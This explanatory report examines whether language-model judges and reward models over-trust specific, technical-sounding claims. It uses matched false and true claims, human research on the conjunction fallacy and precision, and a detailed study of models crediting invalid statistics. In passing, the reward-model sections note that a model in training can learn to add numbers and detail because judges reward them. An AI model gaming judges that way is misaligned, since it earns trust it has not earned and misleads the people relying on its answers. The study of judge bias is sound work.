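# Specificity as a proxy for correctness in language models

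## What it means to trust a claim because it is specific

A judge uses specificity as a proxy for correctness when it trusts a claim for being precise, without checking it. Developers now use language models to evaluate text as well as write it. A model may mark exam answers, search a mathematical proof for errors, or weigh conflicting reports. If an exact figure or a named theorem makes the model more likely to accept a claim, whether or not the claim is sound, the model will miss precise mistakes more often than vague ones.

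Here is one claim, about the atomic clocks aboard GPS satellites, in four versions.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Vague** | The satellite clocks run fast compared with clocks on the ground. | The satellite clocks run slow compared with clocks on the ground. |
| **Specific** | The satellite clocks gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, mainly because clocks tick faster farther from Earth's mass. | The satellite clocks lose about 7 microseconds a day against clocks on the ground, because moving clocks tick more slowly. |

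According to the astronomy department at Ohio State University, the satellites' motion slows their clocks by about 7 microseconds a day, while their height above the Earth speeds them up by about 45, for a net gain of about 38. The specific false version gives the right figure for a real effect but leaves out a larger effect in the opposite direction. Someone who half remembers relativity will recognise part of it. An engineer who acted on it would speed the clocks up by 7 microseconds a day, increasing the daily error from 38 microseconds to 45.

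### Specificity and its companions

Specificity is how much a claim rules out. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) says that a more precise claim commits the speaker to a smaller set of possible worlds, meaning ways things might be. "The clocks run fast" is true whether they gain one microsecond a day or a thousand. "They gain about 38 microseconds a day" excludes nearly all of those worlds, and the clocks run fast in every world that remains. This is why a theory's probability falls as its content grows, a point made in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper*. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) measures specificity by estimating how far a claim narrows a reference group. For example, "Born in London" narrows all people down to the people born there.

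A specific claim can be false while a vaguer version of it is true. Goren and colleagues recall the 2023 debut of Bard, Google's chatbot, which credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Other instruments had taken such pictures nearly two decades earlier. Without the words "very first", the sentence is true. But a system that makes only vague claims is seldom useful, even though it is seldom wrong. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) proposes that a system should word each claim as precisely as its evidence supports, and warns that vagueness alone can make a weak system look trustworthy.

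Technical register and fluency are easy to mistake for specificity. Technical register is the vocabulary and form of expert writing, such as jargon, named methods, theorems and statistics, whether or not the content is sound. "On-orbit oscillators exhibit a relativistic rate offset against terrestrial standards" is in a high technical register, but it rules out less than "the clocks run fast" because it doesn't say whether the clocks run fast or slow. Fluency is how easily a text reads, and a fluent sentence may make almost no definite claim.

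A claim can also be made longer without adding content. In its list of biases in model judges, *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets the false claim "3.11 > 3.8" beside "As we all know, in mathematics, 3.11 is greater than 3.8". Its example of borrowed authority adds an invented textbook citation, with a page number, to the same false claim. The page number makes the citation more specific, but it is not evidence about which decimal is larger.

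Stated confidence is also distinct from specificity. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers, "Possibly the largest city in the US is Los Angeles". The answer is hedged but still fully specific, since it names one city. Wording can also add confidence without adding detail, as the first six words do in this example from *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026): "It is an indisputable fact that hair and nails grow posthumously".

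In real text these features usually occur together. A physicist's paragraph on satellite clocks will probably give the figure, name the effects, cite a source, and be longer and sound more confident than a layman's. A judge that prefers the physicist's paragraph could be responding to any of these features or to the correctness of the physics.

### What model judges and reward models do

A model judge is a language model used to score, compare or verify text written by a person or another model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the common formats. The judge may score a single answer, say from 1 to 10, pick the better of two answers, or mark an answer against a reference, which helps when the judge may not know the facts. Specificity can mislead most when there is no reference. If the judge has a reference answer that reads "gain of 38 microseconds", it only has to compare,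 but without one it has to know the physics, work it out, or go by how the answer looks.

People use these verdicts to rank models, grade proofs and separate reliable sources from unreliable ones. In some systems, a judge checks a model's answer before it reaches the person who asked. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) examines this arrangement for answers that cite legal and technical documents. The claim being judged may also be inside a question. For example, "Why do GPS clocks run slow?" contains a false premise, which is something untrue or meaningless that a question takes for granted. A model that goes straight to explaining has already accepted the premise.

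A reward model is a model trained on human choices between answers, whose scores developers use to train other models. It reads a question Q and an answer R and returns a number, s(Q, R). Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the standard formula linking scores to choices:

P(R₁ preferred to R₂) = σ(s(Q, R₁) − s(Q, R₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

When two answers have equal scores, a person is equally likely to prefer either one, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the choices people made. The formula has no term for truth, so truth affects the scores only to the extent that the people choosing recognised it and cared about it. If they tended to pick answers with numbers in them, a reward model that scores such answers higher will fit the data,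 and a language model trained on those scores will learn to include numbers.

Model judges can fill the same role. In one set-up in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the model in training writes several answers to one prompt, a judge compares them in pairs, and each answer's reward is its average win rate. Judges are also trained, and according to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), the dominant method rewards a judge when its verdict matches the label and ignores its reasons. A judge that picks the right answer because it looks technical therefore gets the same reward as one that found the mistake in the other answer.

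### Over-trust and matched pairs

Over-trust here means trust that rises with specificity when validity does not. Validity is whether a claim's numbers, method or argument hold up when checked. For a bare statement like those in the table, validity and truth are nearly the same. For an argument, they can differ. Another example from Ye and colleagues, "3.8 has fewer digits, so it's a larger number", reaches a true conclusion (3.8 is larger than 3.11) by invalid reasoning.

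Suppose a judge gives the vague false claim about the clocks a 60% chance of being true and the specific false claim 85%. It over-trusts the specific claim by 25 points. Discernment means trusting valid claims more than invalid ones, so if the judge also gives the specific true claim 85%, it has no discernment at that level of detail. Another judge that gives both specific claims 20% does not over-trust, but it has no discernment either, because it has learned to doubt figures whether or not they are correct.

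The definition describes a pattern of verdicts, whether or not the judge is at fault. A judge that cannot check claims might do better on average by trusting precise ones more, and would then over-trust only when a precise claim is wrong.

We can't identify this pattern from ordinary text, because the features that might cause it occur together. Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that simple correlations can attribute one feature's effect to another. A matched pair avoids this problem by using two versions of a text that differ in only one feature, so that a difference in verdict can be attributed to that feature. Ye and colleagues alter an answer without changing its correctness, then check whether the verdict changes. They also give the judge the unaltered question twice, since a judge whose verdicts vary on identical input will seem to respond to almost any alteration.

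Specificity is harder to test this way than the other features are, because making a claim more specific changes what it asserts and so may change whether it is true. Adding a fake citation leaves the claim about decimals unchanged. The tester therefore has to know whether each version is true and needs all four cells of the table, comparing the two false claims to detect over-trust and the two specific claims to detect discernment.

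A single pair of answers can easily mislead. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* pairs a plain true answer (nothing much happens to a phone left charging past 100%) with a false one (the phone dies) that is attributed to a 2021 paper. If a judge picks the false answer, the citation may have swayed it, or the judge may already have been wrong about overcharging. Separating these explanations requires also testing the false answer without the citation.

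Shah and colleagues guard against a different shortcut. They test whether judges notice when an answer cites a document that a newer one has replaced. They pair each faulty answer with a control that keeps the answer the same but moves the date in the question back to before the replacement, so the citation is correct. A judge that objects to every old document catches every fault but fails every control. Shah and colleagues also count a catch only when the judge gives the replacement as its reason. By that standard, a judge that rejected the 7-microsecond claim as "poorly sourced" would get no credit for finding the error.

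It is hard to make pairs of answers that differ in only one feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues have a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result back, so that both versions have been rewritten. This controls for the rewriter's habits, but exaggerating one feature can still change others. Their example of added length, on the benefits of exercise, introduces "at least 30 minutes daily" and the hormone cortisol, so the longer version is also more specific and more technical. Their example of jargon changes help with body weight to the breakdown of fat in fat cells, which also names a mechanism. Results that rest on such pairs may therefore partly reflect these other changes.

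### Preferring an answer and believing it

A judge may pick a specific answer because it would be more useful if true, without having concluded that it is true. Goren and colleagues also point to evaluations in which people or model judges are told to favour specific answers. Choices made under such instructions are weak evidence of what the judge believes.

The wording of the question therefore matters. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which has models evaluate websites, separates predicting which of two sites a person would prefer from marking each thing the user asked for as working, broken or unverifiable. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) similarly asks a model how confidently it could defend an answer if challenged and, separately, how likely the answer is to be true. The specific false claim about the clocks might be rated easier to defend than it is likely to be true, since a debater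 could partly defend it by citing a real effect and its correct size.

Even asking a model directly whether a claim is true only produces another output. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that when a model contradicts itself and does nothing but converse, it is unclear which statement should count as its belief, because there is no other behavior to observe, as there would be with a person. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) responds by treating belief as a hidden state, which researchers estimate from a model's answers to many different prompts about the same case.

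In this report, a model "trusts" a claim if it scores the claim higher, judges it correct, or gives it more weight when forming its own estimate. The last two reflect belief more directly than a preference between answers does, and the evidence is strongest where several of these measures agree.

### Three views

Some think specificity is a reasonable cue, because people who know a subject tend to supply detail, so a judge that cannot check everything should give detail some weight. But Pradhan and Goley (2026) argue in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, based on an experiment with four disagreeing sources, that models credit the appearance of rigour without checking the substance. Others suspect that models trust specific claims mostly because of their length, formatting, confident tone or citations, rather than their specificity.

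These views predict different things. If a judge relies on precision only when it can't check a claim, its trust should drop once it can check and a specific claim turns out to be invalid. If models trust a claim because it looks precise, trust should barely change when someone replaces a sound figure with an impossible one and leaves the rest of the text alone. If other cues explain the trust, the advantage of specific claims should shrink or vanish once those cues are equal in the claims being compared.

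A judge that accepts a flawed proof may be unable to find the flaw, or it may be able to but not have checked. More knowledge would help in the first case. In the second, an instruction to check might be enough, provided it makes the judge better at telling correct claims from incorrect ones and not just more likely to reject any precise claim.

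## The case for trusting specific claims more

Each detail added to a claim is one more thing that could be wrong, so a detailed claim is never more likely to be true than the vaguer claim it contains. But people who know a subject can supply detail more easily than people who don't, so a speaker who offers it may be worth believing. Detail is a stronger sign of knowledge in some speakers than in others.

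### Why detail makes a claim less likely

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, describe the conjunction rule as perhaps the simplest law of probability:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

A and B together can't be more probable than A alone, because A holds in every situation where both hold.

The chance that a report is entirely correct falls quickly as details are added. Suppose a report contains five details, each with a 90% chance of being right, and errors are independent. The chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten such details, it is about 35%.

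These figures assume that the details are independent. If the writer copied all five from one table, they might be either all right or all wrong, and the chance that all are right could be as high as 90%. If no two errors ever occurred together, it would be 50%. The rule itself holds without this assumption, because a report is never more likely to be entirely right than its least likely detail is to be right.

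### Why offering detail can still be evidence

Now suppose a judge meets 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and that the true ones are specific more often:

| | Specific | Vague | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **False** | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Of the 75 specific claims, 60 (80%) are true, compared with 40 of the 125 vague claims (32%). A judge that accepted every specific claim and rejected every vague one would be right 145 times out of 200 without knowing anything about the subject.

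Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer in a form that is easier to adapt:

odds of truth after seeing detail = odds before × (share of true claims with detail ÷ share of false claims with detail)

Here the odds start at 1 to 1 and the ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.15 = 4, so the odds become 4 to 1. The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. If only one claim in ten were true, the same ratio would raise a specific claim's chance of being true to 31%, and a judge that accepted it would usually be wrong.

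The 80% figure is compatible with the conjunction rule, which compares two statements given the same evidence. In the Bayes example the evidence differs, because a speaker's choice to give detail is evidence about the speaker. A listener may reasonably be more confident in "the clocks gain about 38 microseconds a day" from someone who volunteers the figure than in "the clocks run fast" from someone who adds nothing. But after hearing the figure, the listener must still think it at least as likely that the clocks run fast as that they gain about 38 microseconds a day.

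Suppose half of all claims are true, and 60 in every 100 true claims carry detail. If 15 in every 100 false claims also carry detail, a specific claim is true 80% of the time. That chance falls to 67% if 30 in every 100 false claims carry detail, 57% at 45, and 50% at 60, where specificity no longer helps separate true claims from false ones. Easily produced machine-written text pushes the number of detailed false claims up. A person who wants to make a precise false claim has to find or invent the detail, and may lose credibility when someone finds out. A language model can attach a figure and a named mechanism to a false sentence as easily as to a true one, and training on human choices may reward it for doing so. Specificity is equally uninformative if models add detail to every claim, true or false.

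The arithmetic gives only the direction of this change, and its size depends on how often models give detail without good grounds. If models made each claim only as precise as their evidence supported, as *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* proposes, machine-written detail would be informative again.

### Do precise people know more?

Psychologists have measured the link between precision and knowledge in people. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, put 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of 43 or 44 people. One group chose how precisely to answer, such as by century, decade or year. Another gave ranges they were 95% sure contained the answer, and the third gave a best guess with a margin of error. In all three groups, people's narrower answers had smaller errors. The average correlation between the width of an answer and the size of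 its error was between 0.71 and 0.82, which strongly supports treating precision as a sign of accuracy in people's answers.

The answers were nonetheless wrong about half the time. The ranges that people were 95% sure of contained the truth 43% of the time, and the typical person would have had to make them 17 times wider to be right 95% of the time. In the group that chose how finely to answer, the finest answers were right 56% of the time, and answers on the second-coarsest scale were right 51% of the time. When these people knew more, they gave narrower answers and were right about as often as when they knew less.

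A listener who hears an exact year should expect the true year to be close to it, but has little reason to think the exact year is more likely to be right than someone else's "in the nineteenth century". Precision is better evidence for a vaguer version of the speaker's claim than for the claim itself, so it is much less useful to a judge that has to mark the exact claim true or false.

Welsh, Navarro and Begg also found that estimates with more significant figures tended to be more accurate. Precision gave information about accuracy that people's explicit confidence ratings did not, so it may reveal knowledge that speakers don't otherwise report.

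Specificity is least reliable as a sign of correctness when the speaker knows little, which is when a listener most needs such a sign. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little about a question often answered more precisely than their own confidence justified, although they were free to answer as coarsely as they liked. With so little knowledge, any answer vague enough to be safe would have been too vague to be useful. Some people answered "don't know" instead when the experimenters allowed it.

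Tversky and Kahneman suggest that even an honest speaker who is unsure may choose the message with the highest expected value, meaning its usefulness if true multiplied by its chance of being true. "Inflation will be between 6% and 9%" may then be a better forecast than "between 3% and 12%", even though it is more likely to be wrong. In that case, a listener would be mistaken to take the narrower range as a sign of certainty.

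### What listeners make of precision

People prefer a precise answer even when they know it is wrong. In an experiment from Yaniv and Foster's *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), people compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", knowing that the true number was 159. Only the wide range contains 159, but 90% preferred the narrow one.

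The participants already knew the truth, so their choice can't show what they believed. Although they appeared to choose precision over truth, their choice was defensible because the narrow range was far more useful and its midpoint was slightly closer to the correct answer. The middle of the narrow range is 145, which misses by 14, while the middle of the wide range is 175, which misses by 16.

In Yaniv and Foster's explanation, precision can also count against a speaker. They divide the error by the width of the range, so a miss counts for more when the speaker claimed to be exact. "120–140" misses 159 by about one and a half times its width, and "130–132" misses it by 14 times its width. On this account, people should dislike the second answer more, although the two are about equally far from the truth. But listeners credit a speaker for being informative immediately, and they can penalize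 a miss only once they learn the right answer.

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) studied how people judge someone who gives a precise number. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, volunteers looked at other people's answers to geography questions and rated those who wrote "20.85 miles" as more confident than those who wrote "21 miles". The second experiment was a price-guessing game with 163 paid participants, as reported in InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*. Players saw suggestions such as $63 or $60, then chose whose advice to take in later rounds. They preferred the people who had given more precise figures. This choice is closer to belief than the United Nations preference was, since players expected to use the advice.

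Other research is consistent with this result but limits it. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite earlier findings that people choose advisers who give more precise estimates, and that they prefer overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they can't easily find out who was right. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) report that precision stops influencing listeners once they have reason to doubt the speaker's expertise, honesty or willingness to cooperate. People therefore seem to assume that a speaker who gives an exact figure has grounds for it, unless they have reason to think otherwise. The first Bayes table rests on roughly the same assumption.

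### Details that make a better story

In their best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman found that most participants judged a claim more probable than one of its parts. They described Linda to 142 students as a bright and outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. By the conjunction rule, the second option cannot be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it.

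In case students had taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", but 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. The error rate fell to 56% when students were offered a hypothetical $10 bet on one of the two statements. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated both statements, 36% made the error.

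People who knew the subject also made the mistake of rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman asked practising doctors to rank how likely various symptoms were in a patient with a blood clot in the lung. On average, 91% ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone. At a conference of forecasters in 1982, one group gave an average estimate of 0.14% for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. Another group gave an average estimate of 0.47% for the chance of the same break together with a Russian invasion of Poland.

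These errors have less to do with precision than they might seem to. When the experimenters said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the statements correctly. Extra detail made a claim seem more likely when it fitted the description of her or supplied a cause, as the invasion did, and an exact figure does neither. The Linda problem is better evidence that a plausible mechanism can mislead than that a number can. The specific false claim about the GPS clocks contains both a mechanism and a number.

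Later work has found a smaller conjunction fallacy effect and questioned its cause. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, repeated the experiment with mild incentives and found significantly fewer errors. Tversky and Kahneman had already found that people make fewer errors when asked for counts instead of percentages. When they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, 25% did.

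Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people do follow probability theory, but with random errors. In their model a person estimates a probability by counting remembered cases, and misreads each case with a small probability d. The average estimate of a true probability P is then

(1 − 2d)P + d

When d is 0.1, true probabilities of 5% and 4% produce average estimates of 14% and 13.2%. This smaller gap means chance variation will often put the two in the wrong order. Costello and Watts support this account with two experiments. When they combine people's estimates so that the predicted errors cancel, the results come very close to what probability theory requires.

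If the noise model is right, some conjunction errors are evidence only of noise in human judgment, not of an attraction to detail. But in its simple form the model keeps average judgments in the right order, so noise alone should reverse a comparison at most about half the time, well below the observed 85%. Noise also doesn't explain why the errors nearly vanished when Linda's description was removed.

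### Jargon and equations

Technical language can raise a text's ratings even when it adds nothing to the argument. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people explanations of psychological findings, some good and some bad ones that only restated the finding. Half of the explanations contained irrelevant neuroscience, such as a remark that brain scans point to frontal lobe circuitry. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) recount the results for 81 novices, 22 neuroscience students and 48 experts in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. All three groups rated the good explanations higher than the bad ones. Adding neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations but not the experts', and the experts rated good explanations lower when they included it.

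Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) reports that most had failed by then. In its experiments, people found the neuroscience persuasive when it supported what they already believed and criticised the same study when it didn't. A later meta-analysis of 60 experiments and 13,800 participants, cited by Väth and colleagues, found a mild but highly significant effect among laypeople. Several studies have found that the added length doesn't account for the effect.

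Väth and colleagues' results are mixed. Over 14 years, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation in class, on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and left the bad one's near zero. An online study with 430 people, using 18 different findings, did reproduce the effect, mostly among people with less expertise. In that study, people with more expertise were less swayed by the neuroscience, but they were not significantly better at telling good explanations from bad.

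Mathematics can have a similar effect. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two research abstracts from 0 to 100. He added a sentence to the end of one abstract, with an equation that came from an unrelated paper and made no sense there. On average, the equation raised an abstract's rating by 4.7 points. The gain was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences and 13.9 among those in other fields such as education. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated the altered abstract 1.3 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read over 100 papers as among those who had read 10 to 100.

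The average gain was small compared with the variation between people, whose individual gains had a standard deviation of 21 points. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if people used mathematics as a cue only when they couldn't judge it. Someone who can't read an equation in a published abstract may reasonably assume that its author could, because that is usually true. In Eriksson's experiment that assumption was wrong, and only the readers with technical degrees seem to have noticed. He points out that the two groups might differ in ways other than mathematical training.

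### Do language models obey the conjunction rule?

Language models usually get the famous version right, but it appears in their training data. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether models had learned the rule or only the example. They generated new problems by combining names, ages, jobs and life stories, then made matched pairs by changing a detail that doesn't affect the logic. In one pair, Kai is a community leader who cares about his cultural heritage. The shorter option gives only his job. The longer option adds that he takes part in cultural preservation in one version, and that he learns the ukulele in the other. The shorter option is more likely in both versions, so a model that applies the rule should do equally well on them.

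For each kind of change, Jiang, Xie and colleagues counted the pairs where a model was right before the change and wrong after it, and the pairs where the reverse happened. If the change doesn't matter, the two counts should be about equal. The counts differed, and the researchers concluded that most of the models they tested relied on superficial patterns. In one example, GPT-4 solved a new problem after seeing the Linda problem as a worked example, but failed when the worked example used the name Bob instead of Linda.

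Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, found a model making the opposite mistake. They edited 97 well-known puzzles slightly to make each one trivial. In their version of the Linda problem, the description explicitly includes that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and the question is whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is active in the feminist movement. The second is certain from the description, but OpenAI's o1 chose the bank teller. Its response explained the conjunction fallacy correctly and quoted the options from the original puzzle, though neither option it was given was a conjunction.

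Across the whole set, o1 solved 87% of the original puzzles and 60% of the trivial ones. OpenAI's later model o3 scored 88% and 74%. On a subset of 64, every model did better when the trivial puzzle had a new setting and vocabulary, so the resemblance to the famous puzzle caused some of the errors. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and today's are far more capable, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current model would do. But the o1 answer still suggests that a model that gives the right answer about Linda may be remembering it.

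Even a model that has learned that adding detail cannot make a claim more probable may get no chance to apply that rule. Tversky and Kahneman found that statistical training helped people when they saw both statements and the overlap was obvious. When different people rated the short and the long statement, trained and untrained people gave similar answers. Similarly, a model judge that scores one report at a time receives the detailed claim without the vaguer one, and nothing prompts it to account for how much each detail lowers the claim's probability.

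### When the cue is sound

Specificity deserves weight when, among the claims a judge sees, true ones are detailed more often than false ones. A developer can measure this by filling in the table above with claims whose truth is known. The ratio will differ between sources, so one measured on textbooks shouldn't be applied to anonymous posts or another model's output. It can also change once writers learn what the judge rewards. If detail raises scores, writers with nothing better to offer gain the most from adding it, and the same applies to a model in training.

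Specificity is better evidence of correctness when the speaker was free to be vague or to say "don't know", and stands to lose something if a specific claim is wrong. A witness who can decline to estimate a car's speed tells us more by giving a figure than one whom a lawyer has pressed for a number. Language models acting as judges often read answers written under similar pressure, because a prompt that asks for an exact figure will usually get one.

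The detail must also be relevant to the point at issue, as a figure for the clocks' daily gain is to whether they run fast. An equation from an unrelated paper isn't relevant to anything in the abstract.

Finally, specificity is only a substitute for checking a claim. Once a judge has worked out the answer for itself, a figure in the claim is no further evidence that the claim is true. If the check shows that the claim is false, the judge should give it no credit for being detailed. Impossible statistics are the clearest case, because simple arithmetic exposes them no matter who states them, yet there is evidence that models still give them credit.

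## The case that models credit the appearance of rigour

The main evidence for this view is one large experiment that Pradhan and Goley of Amazon published in June 2026. They showed language models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, and asked for a best estimate. When one source, an analyst, backed a figure with faulty statistics, the models' estimates moved almost as far towards it as when the statistics were sound.

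In Pradhan and Goley's tables, most of the models' trust came from the description of a suitable method, and bad numbers added the most trust where the fault was hardest to see. These results support a narrower conclusion than the one they draw, which is that models trust a source for sounding like competent analysis, whether or not its numbers are valid.

### Four sources and six messages

In the experiment's three scenarios, an investment firm wants to know what share of customers a start-up keeps, a marketing team wants to know how much revenue a campaign earned per dollar of advertising, and a county health department wants to know what share of residents have a disease. The sources in the investment scenario are a partner at the firm, a bank, one of the start-up's customers, and the firm's analyst.

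The analyst's message comes in six versions. In the investment scenario they are:

| Version | What the analyst gives as grounds for "75% retention" |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | "My churn model" |
| Sound method only | 18 months of sales data on 2,400 accounts, with a correction for comparing several groups of customers |
| Sound method, valid statistics | The same, plus a 95% confidence interval of 72–78% |
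| Sound method, invalid statistics | The same method, with an interval of 74.97–75.03% and a p-value of 0.0000001 |
| Misplaced jargon only | A technique that doesn't suit the question, "normalized against the cohort baseline with a heteroskedasticity adjustment" |
| Misplaced jargon with statistics | The same, plus a measure of fit, R² = 0.89 |

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect.

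In the other two scenarios, the valid and invalid messages differ in a single number. The marketing analyst's p-value changes from 0.006 to 0.00003, and the health analyst's correlation changes from 0.71 to 0.97. These are close to ideal matched pairs. The investment pair is a little less closely matched, because only the invalid message includes a p-value.

Pradhan and Goley also varied which sources agreed, whether they disclosed conflicts of interest, and how senior the boss sounded. That made 2,304 combinations per scenario, and each model answered every combination 20 times. The six models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, and two open-weight models, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. Stronger models have since overtaken all of them.

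To measure how far a model follows the analyst, Pradhan and Goley use what they call the Source Preference Index:

index = (model's estimate − consensus) ÷ (analyst's value − consensus)

The consensus is the average of the other sources' figures. An index of 0 means the model kept to the consensus, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure. In one trial, the analyst put retention at 49%, while the other sources gave 85%, 82% and 80%, an average of 82.3%. Sonnet estimated 52–55%. The midpoint of that range gives an index of (53.5 − 82.3) ÷ (49 − 82.3), or about 0.86.

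The index measures influence, not error, because the scenarios have no true answer. Unless stated otherwise, the results below come from trials in which the analyst disagreed with everyone else.

Adding a sound method and valid statistics to the bare claim raised the index by 0.445 on average, while disclosing a conflict of interest changed it by only 0.056. Making the boss sound senior had no effect on average across all the trials, including those in which other sources agreed with the analyst.

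### What is wrong with the numbers

The investment analyst's interval is far too narrow for the sample. When a share p comes from n independent cases, its standard error, meaning the typical size of its sampling error, is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400) ≈ 0.0088

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, or about 3.5 percentage points. The analyst's interval is 0.06 points wide, nearly 60 times narrower. Halving an interval takes four times as many cases, so this one would need about 8 million accounts. Even one customer out of 2,400 deciding differently would change the rate by about 0.04 points, which is more than the 0.03 points the interval allows on either side of 75%.

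The marketing fault takes more knowledge to find. The analyst compares 14 regions, some of which saw the campaign. A permutation test could check this result by counting how many of the possible ways to divide the regions would have produced a difference at least as large. With seven regions in each group, there are 3,432 possible divisions. The actual division always counts, which is why Phipson and Smyth (2010) titled their paper *Permutation p-values should never be zero*. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1 ÷ 3,432, or about 0.00029, roughly ten times the analyst's 0.00003.

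The minimum doubles if the analyst counts differences in either direction, because swapping the two groups gives a difference of the same size. An uneven split also raises the minimum, because there are fewer ways to make such a split.

But the analyst's message never mentions a permutation test, and other tests have no such floor. Even for permutation tests, *permApprox* (2026) describes a way to approximate very small p-values by fitting a smooth curve, because the exact ones come in coarse steps. The rest of the message doesn't expose the fault either. It reports a return of 4.2 dollars per dollar spent, with an interval of 3.1 to 5.3. An ordinary test against breaking even, a return of 1, would give a p-value near 0.00000001. A reader who assumed such a test would find 0.00003 unremarkable, and might be more puzzled by the "valid" 0.006.

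The health figure is only suspicious. The analyst's model estimates infections partly from virus levels in wastewater, and its correlation of 0.97 is meant to be implausibly high. Random error in two measurements weakens the correlation between them. Apart from chance, the correlation should not exceed √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the shares of each measurement's variation that aren't random error. Pradhan and Goley put this ceiling at 0.75 at most, and the highest published correlation between wastewater and clinical data at about 0.87.

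A careful epidemiologist would question a correlation of 0.97 but couldn't call it impossible, because published correlations go higher. A systematic review in the *Journal of Hazardous Materials* (2023) found 133 correlations for COVID-19, ranging from −0.38 to 0.99. One hospital study, *Wastewater surveillance and an automated robot*, reports 0.99 using ten-day averages. *Statistical Relationship Between Wastewater Data and Case Notifications for COVID-19 Surveillance* (Haraguchi, Klaassen and colleagues, 2025) is closer to what the analyst describes. It compares reported cases in 107 US counties with the cases its model predicted from wastewater, and reports a median correlation of 0.904.

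So only the investment message contains enough information to prove its own statistics wrong. A model may accept the other two figures because it lacks specialist knowledge, or because it reasonably gives the analyst the benefit of the doubt.

### How much credit the bad numbers earned

Valid statistics made the analyst more influential than the method description alone did. Invalid statistics produced about 74% of that increase, averaged over the six models and three scenarios. As Pradhan and Goley argue, a rational reader would give impossible statistics no more credit than no statistics, so the figure should have been zero or lower.

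The increase was modest. The models' average index was 0.555 with valid statistics and 0.512 with invalid ones. If that 0.043 gap is the missing 26%, valid statistics added about 0.17 to the index and invalid ones about 0.12. The method description alone accounted for the remaining 0.28 of the 0.445 gain over a bare claim.

The average also hides a large difference between scenarios. Pradhan and Goley calculate the analyst's share of the total influence of all four sources, where 25% would be equal weight. Averaging their figures for the five models other than GPT 5.4 gives:

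| | Bare claim | Sound method only | With valid statistics | With invalid statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Investment** | 22% | 41% | 59% | 48% |
| **Marketing** | 38% | 64% | 78% | 79% |

In the investment scenario, invalid statistics added about a third as much influence as valid ones. They added none for Opus and Sonnet, where the analyst's share was 60% and 44% respectively, the same as when the message had no statistics. In the marketing scenario, invalid statistics added at least as much influence as valid ones in all five models. This measure is rougher than the index because it includes trials in which other sources agreed with the analyst, but the contrast between the scenarios is too large for that to matter much.

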